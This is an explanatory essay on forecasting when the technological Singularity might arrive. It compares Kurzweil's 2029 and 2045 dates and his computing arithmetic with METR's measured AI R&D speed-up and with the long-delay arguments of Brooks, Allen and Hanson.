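# Could the Singularity be delayed by two centuries or never happen? Forecasting a single transformative date under uncertainty

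## What the Singularity is and what a forecast of its date says

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven technological change becomes too fast and too deep for people to foresee or follow. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and the idea's best-known advocate, dated it to around 2045 in a 2005 book and kept that date in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). Some technology executives now say it has already begun. Other people expect it to take another century or two, and some expect it never to happen. These forecasts are hard to compare because the people who make them often have different events in mind, and because a year alone gives little indication of how sure the forecaster is.

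The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point near which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Physicists adopted it for the centre of a black hole. It has been applied to human history since at least the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann talked with a colleague about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Three later writers gave the word its current senses.

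### Three events with one name

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

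The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats Good's loop as the core sense of "singularity" and distinguishes it from a speed explosion, which people often confuse with it. The two are separate because machines' intelligence and speed could each increase without the other. To see how a speed explosion would work, suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would in theory be infinite. Chalmers grants that physics rules this out, but Good's argument does not depend on infinite speed.

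Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw the Singularity as a limit to human foresight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones would drive events from then on. Those minds could come from a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close link between person and machine, or biology. Without greater-than-human intelligence, Vinge thought, rapid progress would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, and he would not have called that a Singularity.

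In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He expected it to complete the merger of human thought with human technology. In his 2024 book, he predicts more concretely that people will connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in remote computers and so multiply their intelligence millions of times. Kurzweil insists that growth will remain finite and that the word "singularity" is a metaphor. He also finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to see past the horizon that Vinge thought opaque.

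The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted ideas about the Singularity into schools and observed that their modest claims support one another while their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend today's trend in computer power smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Kurzweil's method of dating the Singularity needs that trend to hold. But if Vinge's strong claim is right, nobody can make that forecast, and if Good's loop runs as fast as its strongest advocates expect, the trend breaks soon after those machines arrive.

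### Why two dates may not disagree

In a hypothetical 2050, AI systems design their own successors without human engineers, each generation arrives sooner than the last, and no healthy person has a brain implant. Good's Singularity has clearly happened, but Kurzweil's has not. A forecaster who said the Singularity would come "by 2050", meaning the self-improvement loop, and another who said "not before 2100", meaning the merger of humans and machines, would both still be right.

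A similar confusion arose in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk said much the same that week. Shivam pointed out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman had been more careful in an essay a year before, where he described only a "larval" form of machines improving machines and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code unaided. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had defined the term, and in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* he went through the available definitions and found that the present world met none of them. His case is strongest against Kurzweil's definition, since nobody has merged with a machine. It is weaker against Vinge's, which depends on whether people can still see ahead. Marcus thinks they can, Altman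 might well disagree, and there is no agreed test to settle it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, introduced his October speech at the International Monetary Fund's meeting with the view that the world is in the "early stages" of the Singularity (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). This treats the Singularity as a period, and people might date its beginning quite differently from its height. *Have we reached the AI singularity?* (The Week, 2026) reports a further difficulty, raised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone who falls into a large black hole crosses the point of no return without noticing. If the Singularity is like that, people could date it only in retrospect, if at all.

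### The thresholds that forecasters usually date

Most published forecasts are not about the Singularity in any of these senses. They concern some level of AI that might lead to it.

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains; Chalmers suggests a gap as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale.

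Someone can accept that one of these has arrived and still reject the Singularity. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively been achieved, and by August, according to The Week, he was dismissing talk of the Singularity as made up. These positions are consistent because Good's loop requires machines that repeatedly improve machines, and human-level ability is at most where the loop starts. Kurzweil expects a machine to pass a demanding version of the Turing test (holding a written conversation that nobody can tell from a human's) by 2029, and the Singularity sixteen years later. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to something above the best humans, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thought years was a reasonable guess too. Anyone who turns a date for AGI into a date for the Singularity is estimating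 the gap between them, usually without stating the estimate.

None of these thresholds has a sharp boundary. The philosopher Toby Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan sensibly for being inside it, but they cannot name the step at which they entered. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) forecasts transformative AI because that is the deadline that matters for planning, and he offers several markers for it, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable or has doubled the pace of technological progress. One reader objected that the markers are vague and could arrive years apart. Ord agreed, but doubted that a sharp definition would work better. If the event is AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely, the forecast will depend on the last few, most unusual jobs, which may have little to do with when the world changes.

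Forecasters pick a definition and state it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dates three milestones in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The first is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the third is superintelligence. Matching dates can mislead as easily as different ones, because they may refer to different events. Ord reports that another forecaster, Ege Erdil, has a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kurzweil, who disagrees with Erdil, gives the same year for the Singularity.

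### What a forecaster commits to

A point forecast, such as "2045", names one date and gives no probabilities. Many forecasts are looser. Good gave a latest date when he wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, roughly "not before 2040", but he put the chance of it before 2100 above one-half. Vinge gave both an earliest and a latest date. A forecast of "never" rules out every date, so it is a much stronger claim than "not before 2100".

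Many forecasts are also conditional. The AI Futures Project's dates apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Chalmers argued only for what would happen "absent defeaters", and he counted disasters, a lack of desire to build such machines, and deliberate prevention as defeaters. If governments halted AI research next year, neither forecast would be wrong, but neither could be used to date the event.

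The fullest form of forecast gives a probability for each period and for the event never happening. The figures below are invented to represent one forecaster's view at the start of 2027, and the calculations divide each decade's probability equally among its years as a simplifying assumption.

| Period | Probability that the event happens in it | Running total | Yearly chance at the start of the period |
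|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 20% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 2037–2046 | 25% | 45% | 3.1% |
| 2047–2056 | 15% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2057–2066 | 12% | 72% | 3.0% |
| 2067–2076 | 8% | 80% | 2.9% |
| 2077–2086 | 6% | 86% | 3.0% |
| 2087–2096 | 5% | 91% | 3.6% |
| After 2096 | 3% | 94% | – |
| Never | 6% | 100% | – |

The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Here the median is 2050, the year in which the running total passes 50%. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. We can't identify one such year from a table by decade, but the peak lies between 2037 and 2046, when each year gets 2.5%, more than any year before or after. The peak comes earlier than the median because the probability has a long tail of later dates. This is common in real forecasts. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI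 Futures Project, had 2028 as his most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030.

An 80% interval runs from the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which that chance reaches 90%. In the table, it runs from the end of 2031 to the end of 2094, about 63 years, and the forecaster still gives a one-in-five chance that the truth lies outside it. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

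The last column needs more care. The yearly chance, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before:

yearly chance = probability of that year ÷ (100% − running total up to that year)

As of 2027, the forecast gives the Singularity a 2.5% chance of happening in 2037 and a 0.6% chance of happening in 2077. But 80% of the probability falls before 2077, so if the Singularity hasn't happened by then, its chance of happening that year is 0.6% divided by the remaining 20%, or 3%. The same calculation for 2037, when 80% of the probability remains, gives 3.1%. Someone who kept to this forecast through fifty years without the Singularity would therefore think it about as likely in the coming year as it had seemed in 2037.

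The 6% in the bottom row is the probability that the Singularity never happens, and it is separate from the 3% for dates after 2096. Forecasters who leave it out can give a false impression even if they report every date correctly. Suppose a second forecaster halves every dated figure in the table and moves the rest to "never", which then holds 53%. Both forecasters would give a median of 2048 for when the Singularity will come *if* it comes. But the second forecast has no overall median date, and its 80% interval has no upper end, because its dated probabilities add up to only 47%.

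## The case for a near date: Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive in 2029, and since 2005 that the Singularity will occur in 2045. He derives both dates from a general theory of how technology develops, which covers much more than the falling price of computers. The two dates depend on this theory to different degrees.

### The law of accelerating returns

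*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's best tools to build the next generation, so each stage of progress arrives sooner than the last. In a second loop, people put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil thinks biological evolution works the same way and regards technology as its continuation.

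Exponential growth usually runs out, and Kurzweil accepts that it does for any single technology. Each one follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, becomes rapid, and levels off as the technology nears its limits. He argues that a different technology then takes over and begins a new S-curve. He counts five such technologies in computing since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

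His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 bought after inflation. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. So the growth rate was itself growing, and Kurzweil offers a small model to explain why. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to W at a rate proportional to V. This gives

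dW/dt = c × W

and both quantities grow exponentially. If spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, the computing power at work on new designs is N × V, and

dW/dt = c × N × W

Now the growth rate of W is c × N, which rises every year. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, and he fits a curve of that kind to his 49 machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

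On this curve, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. The most important assumption is that computing power (V) stays proportional to knowledge (W), so a given gain in knowledge always adds the same amount of computing power, however much people already know. Kurzweil considers this conservative because separate inventions tend to multiply each other's effects. His critics think that each further improvement gets harder.

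Kurzweil claims to predict the overall course of technology, not particular inventions. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), a set of questions and answers about his book, he compares inventions to molecules in a gas, where nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the gas as a whole follows reliable laws. He also estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. (A plain ten-year doubling gives nearly 15,000.) This estimate is much harder to check than the claim about computers, because progress in general has no agreed unit.

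### From $1,000 of computing to 2045

Kurzweil reaches 2045 by comparing the computing power built in a year with that of all living human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the steps from his 2005 book. He puts one brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion brains come to 10²⁶. He expects the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, enough to buy $1,000 worth of computing a billion times.

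| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Lots of $1,000 that the world spends in a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Computing capacity built in that year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all living human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

The first column uses the low end of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, which goes up to 10²⁹. He doesn't count that stage as the Singularity because he thinks intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He sets the date at 2045, when he expects it to reach a billion times that of humanity.

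AI Impacts can see why machine intelligence a billion times humanity's might serve as an upper bound, but not why machines equal to all of humanity would fail to transform the world a decade earlier. On Kurzweil's curve, setting the threshold at a billion times rather than a million times delays the date by about seven years, and by much more if growth is slower.

To get from the first column to the second in about thirteen years, the computing power that a dollar buys would have to double every five months, or every eight months from the top of Kurzweil's range. Actual growth has been slower. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which is one doubling every sixteen months. A yearly doubling would have given a factor of more than 250,000. A newsletter essay, Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), finds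 that $1,000 of computing in 2023 fell short of Kurzweil's earlier projection by a factor of about a hundred.

If the sixteen-month doubling continues, $1,000 will buy roughly 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045. Letters from Prometheus treats that as the best case and considers 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ much more likely. Even at 10¹⁹, a trillion dollars would buy only a hundred times humanity's capacity, which is ten million times less than the 2005 book requires for the Singularity. No plausible increase in spending would close that gap. Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book that the Singularity is still on schedule, but it is behind schedule by the arithmetic of the 2005 book.

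The "billion-fold" and "million-fold" figures in accounts of Kurzweil's 2045 forecast measure different things, so the smaller figure does not mean he has cut his forecast by a factor of a thousand. In 2005, he predicted that the machine intelligence created during 2045 would be a billion times greater than all the human intelligence alive in 2005. The million-fold figure, from his 2024 book, applies to the minds of people who merge with machines.

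Kurzweil has blurred the distinction himself. *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* quotes him as saying that by merging with machines people will multiply their own "effective intelligence a billion fold". The two billion-fold figures agree only if everyone gets an equal share of the new machines, because 10³⁵ calculations per second divided among ten billion people gives each person the equivalent of a billion brains. A million-fold gain for everyone would take a thousandth of that total, which is still far more than the sixteen-month trend delivers.

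### Why 2029 is a separate claim

In the 2005 questions and answers, Kurzweil says machines will match human intelligence within a quarter of a century. He calls this "just the precursor" to the Singularity, which he says will come later, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that people without enhancements can't follow.

The 2029 date requires hardware equal to one human brain and software to match. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the hardware by 2020. For the software, he expected neuroscientists to have good working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, which AI researchers could draw on. Computing has not become as cheap as he expected, but this hardly affects the 2029 date because AI companies can spend far more than $1,000 on one system. The 2045 date requires either the vast quantity of hardware in the table or, in the newer version, a working connection between brains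 and computers. Letters from Prometheus estimates that this connection would need millions to tens of millions of channels. So a machine might pass Kurzweil's Turing test in 2029, and win him his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, while engineers in 2045 still have no safe way to connect brains to computers.

Kurzweil has kept to both dates. At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, he said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, although its definition may be vague, according to a Korean newspaper report by 이 (2026), *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*. He expects brains and AI to merge so closely in the early 2030s that people will struggle to tell where a thought came from. *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), on the Hungarian news site ma.hu, reported in September that he still stood by both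 dates. Many experts now expect AGI sooner than he does. In a remark quoted by NAB Amplify, Kurzweil said this had turned him from an optimist into a pessimist, though his forecast had not changed.

Kurzweil claims that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate. Letters from Prometheus reports that volunteers on the internet forum LessWrong found a lower rate. They checked 172 predictions he made in 1999 for the following ten years and judged 42% true, 46% false and the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. However, many of the predictions that had failed for 2009 had come true by 2020. Kurzweil tends to be right about the direction of change but too early about its date. This is a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat after 2029, though the recent pace of AI research is a reason to expect it sooner.

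### Earlier dates, and the claim that it has begun

Vinge's dates were earlier. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected that computers would first need the power of a human brain, and that the software would then take many false starts. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the window from 2005 to 2030 has four years left. Vinge was predicting when superhuman minds would arrive, so his forecast is closer to Kurzweil's for 2029 than to his for 2045, although Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after they arrived.

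In July 2026, Sam Altman said that we are already "in the singularity". Marcus traces similar statements by Elon Musk back to 2017. Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the word has a precise meaning, which is that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's language models do neither. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same however much people use it, and making a better model takes a new training run that people have to start. They also think it makes no sense to say that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, because human and machine abilities don't lie on a single scale.

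If there is no such scale, a Singularity defined in this way can't happen at any date, so the second argument is an objection to the concept. The first argument is based on too strict a requirement. Good's loop requires machines to do the work of designing better machines, but they don't have to alter themselves while they run. Riemer and Peter accept that models already generate training data and write some of the code around them. The important questions are how much of the design work machines do and how much that speeds up the next round.

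### The measured speed-up in AI research

The best evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Its staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

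One of the numbers behind this is a 1.9-times speed-up in Anthropic's progress since October 2025, based on the company's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express quotes it in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though it stresses that this share is uncertain. If both figures are right, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

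This is better evidence for a near date than a chart of computer prices, because it measures the feedback loop directly. It also fits Kurzweil's general principle that each generation of tools helps to build the next. But the gain came from better research, not cheaper computing, so it doesn't fix his argument for 2045.

According to Infobae's summary, METR cautioned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may overstate the improvement in general ability, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous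 work would soon play a larger part.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made the work harder to verify but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

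The finding's implications for a date depend on whether the acceleration continues. If a milestone is twenty years away at the old pace, a single lasting doubling of speed brings it to ten. That is a large change, but an intelligence explosion requires every round of improvement to add further speed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI systems that develop their successors without human help) less than a year away, and he also lists ways this could fail to happen. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in that conclusion. Evidence from one year at one company makes 2029 look more credible for human-level AI but has almost no bearing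 on brain implants.

### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough to meet Kurzweil's 2045 date. They thought the software would also require a massive acceleration in the scientific understanding of the brain. They expected that understanding to get harder instead, because each discovery about the brain reveals more variation and structure to explain. They called this the complexity brake, in a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes. Allen and Greaves allowed that a Singularity might come one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming".

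Kurzweil had already answered in his 2005 book that knowledge of the brain grows exponentially too. He pointed out that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. This is a weak reply. More data does not necessarily bring more understanding, and AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so he has not shown that the software will arrive in time.

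A better reply is that nobody has to understand the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that people can scan and simulate a system without knowing how it works. Events have supported his conclusion, though not through scanning or simulation. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen had listed three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Today's language models belong to the third category, since engineers trained them on huge quantities of text without a working theory of the brain or a copy of one.

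So the complexity brake is now a much weaker objection to 2029. It is still a serious objection to 2045 in Kurzweil's sense, because a link that extends human thought has to work with the brain as it is. It also applies to research more generally. As Letters from Prometheus puts it, a Singularity requires technological capabilities to grow consistently faster than the difficulty of extending them. METR's figures suggest that this is happening at Anthropic for now.

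### Cheaper computing and economic growth

The Australian economist John Quiggin took the trend in computing seriously when he discussed Kurzweil's book in 2005, and he returned to the argument in October 2026. He argued that the effect of ever-cheaper computing on the economy, even after a thousand-fold improvement in computers, depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If the price of computing halves and people buy four times as much, they spend twice as much on it as before. Computing then takes up a growing share of the economy, and eventually the whole economy grows at roughly the pace of computer technology. But if people buy only 1.4 times as much, their spending falls by about 30%. Computing then shrinks towards being a free good of little economic weight, while the rest of the economy grows as slowly as before.

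So far the American economy does not appear to have accelerated as markedly as Kurzweil expected. Productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019, according to Letters from Prometheus, although the later period includes the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024 real growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil concedes that there is a "productivity puzzle".

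The reply to Quiggin is that AI differs from earlier digital technology. The economist Robert Gordon observed in 2012 that recent inventions had mostly given people smaller and more convenient ways to communicate and amuse themselves. They did little to replace labour, but AI can replace it, so demand for computing could spread into every kind of work and move the economy onto Quiggin's first path. Forecasters who accept this still expect much less than a Singularity. Letters from Prometheus cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will raise productivity by 16% to 33% over one or two decades, and a McKinsey estimate of up to 4% a year, which would double it in about eighteen years. Quiggin's argument barely weakens the case for 2029, since human-level AI could exist for years before it affected national statistics. But it is a serious problem for anyone who infers from the price of computing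 that the world will be transformed.

### Dates within a forecaster's lifetime

Some critics question the forecasters' motives, implying that people who hope to escape death pick a date that will save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, looked at colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She plotted each predicted date against the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy, and the two matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later generalized this into the claim that most favourable predictions about a future technology fall just within the forecaster's lifetime. He called it the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

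Maes based her idea on only a handful of colleagues. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it on a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). From a database of 257 predictions, they took 95 that gave a date for AI and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. Many dates fell well before the forecaster's likely death and many well after it, so the law did not hold. They did find that forecasters tended to place AI some 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Kurzweil's dates don't fit that pattern either, since 2029 was thirty years away when he chose it and 2045 was forty.

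Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, which is 27 years too late to fit Maes's pattern. The charge fits his forecast about life extension much better. In April 2026 he said that from 2032, when he would be 84, medicine would add at least a year to life expectancy every year, so people would stop dying of old age. In 2016, as I recall, he put this turning point at around 2029. A wish to live may well explain his confidence in that forecast and is a good reason to give it little weight. The arguments for human-level AI by 2029 do not depend on his confidence about life extension.

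## The case for a delay of a century or two

Suspicion that forecasters choose convenient dates has led some critics to propose much later ones. In January 2012 Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in his Scientific American column *In the Year 9595* that for once he would like to hear a futurist predict something for the year 2525 or 7510. He thought AI that matches human intelligence was "centuries away". He pointed out that neuroscientists had mapped the entire nervous system of a tiny roundworm and still could not explain how the worm thinks, while a human mind is billions of times more complex. This is the complexity brake argument again, and today's language models have weakened it in the same way. The suspicion about dates is not much stronger, because if the event ever happens, some generation will live through it, and the forecasters in that generation who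 say so will be right.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the economist Robin Hanson, who have both worked on AI, argue for a long delay in more detail.

### Ford's survey and the driverless car

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Five declined to guess. The other 18 gave years ranging from 2029 (Kurzweil) to 2200 (Brooks), with an average of 2099. Ford calls the survey "very informal" and reports that many interviewees thought the number of remaining hurdles was unknown.

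Brooks suspected, correctly, that his own answer had skewed the average a little. The other 17 guesses average 2093, about six years earlier. Without Kurzweil's guess as well, the remaining 16 average 2097, so Brooks was not the only one in 2018 to expect a late date. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, few of the interviewees expected deep learning, the method behind today's language models, to reach humanlike intelligence without some new idea.

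By 2019 Brooks wished he had said 2300. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he argued that a machine with human-level general intelligence ought to be able to drive as well as a person, so AGI can't arrive before machines can drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that his son would never need a licence. By 2019 he said that driverless cars would join the roads slowly, over "30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far off, and probably much further, because he thinks it requires much more than the ability to drive.

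If accepted, this argument rules out AGI before some point between 2049 and 2069. The remaining 130 years or more to 2200 rest on Brooks's judgement of how much harder general intelligence is than driving. The earlier bound is shaky too. One of Brooks's readers collected interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual phase-in over the following decades. Brooks replied that Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to cars that can go anywhere without help. But how long a technology takes to spread depends on factories and regulators as well as on what the machine can do, and a lower bound on AGI should depend only on when a machine *can* drive.

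When Brooks wrote, every experimental driverless vehicle on public roads had a human safety driver. By 2025 Waymo, the successor to Google's project, was running taxis without safety drivers in five major American cities, and Brooks expects it to reach ten in 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts this as less than the industry promised. Remote staff can tell a confused car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers go out to close doors that passengers have left open. In May 2026 Waymo cut back its use of freeways after several safety incidents. Seven years into a wait that Brooks expected to last at least thirty, machines can do most of the job but not all of it. That may not matter for an intelligence explosion, because a machine could design better machines without being able to drive.

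Brooks grades his dated predictions every January, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and several are still open. He expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. These are earliest dates, so they are consistent with AGI arriving in either 2060 or 2300.

Brooks's newer argument, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, concerns the pace of technology in general. He writes that a research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Software then takes twenty years or more to scale up, and hardware takes longer still. Technologies that reshaped the economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, took more than fifty years of use at scale to do so. If AI still lacks one important idea,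 the minimum times for these stages add up to eighty years, or about 2106. That is a reasonable case for roughly a century before AI transforms the world, though adoption would take up most of that time.

A reader suggested that these cycles are getting shorter. Brooks answered that people had believed the same in all his examples. His warning is fair, but AI, unlike container shipping, can do some of the work of improving itself. METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest that this has already begun to shorten the research stage.

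### Hanson's percentages

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. When he returned to one of the field's conferences in 2012, he asked himself how far it had come. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in twenty years his own area, which uses probability theory, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. At a steady pace,

total time = 20 years ÷ fraction of the distance covered

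which gives 400 years at 5% and 200 years at 10%. Twenty of those years had already passed.

Over the next five years, Hanson asked experts he met from other areas the same question. He asked about each field as it was defined twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine it to fit its successes. The last column of the table below extrapolates some of their answers linearly.

| Field | Expert and year asked | Distance covered in 20 years | Straight-line date for human level |
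|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Natural language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Natural language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3994 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 2396 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5997 |
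| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | – |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the calculation to all of Hanson's answers and got a median of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives this figure, because 5% progress in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020. AI Impacts did the same with a larger survey from 2016, in which machine-learning researchers estimated how far their subfields had come since they joined them. The 107 answers gave a median of 36 years from 2020, which puts human-level AI in 2056. The researchers' direct estimates of the date had the same median.

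Part of the tenfold gap comes from differences in experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers from researchers with less than ten years' experience imply 24 more years, answers from those with ten or more imply 86, and answers from those with twenty or more imply 142. The last group had only eight people.

Hanson thinks we should trust the veterans. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that someone who has seen many problems can list the simplifications behind an impressive demonstration, while a newcomer is more likely to conclude that machines are almost there. But veterans and newcomers would also differ if progress had accelerated, because a researcher who joined in 1996 averages the recent fast years with many slow ones, while one who joined in 2012 has seen only the fast ones. Two-thirds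 of the respondents in 2016 reported acceleration, as did four of the nine experts who answered that question for Hanson. If they were right, extrapolating in a straight line from the veterans' answers gives too late a date.

### What the straight line assumes

Extending the line means extrapolating growth in computing power as well as the experts' percentages. In the two decades before Hanson's post, the computing power available for AI research grew roughly a thousandfold, and "current rates of progress" include that growth. Over another 372 years, or 18.6 periods of twenty years, computing power would grow by a factor of 1,000^18.6, or about 10⁵⁶. That is far beyond any physical limit. Evolution produced the human brain with vastly less computation, so human-level AI surely doesn't need so much.

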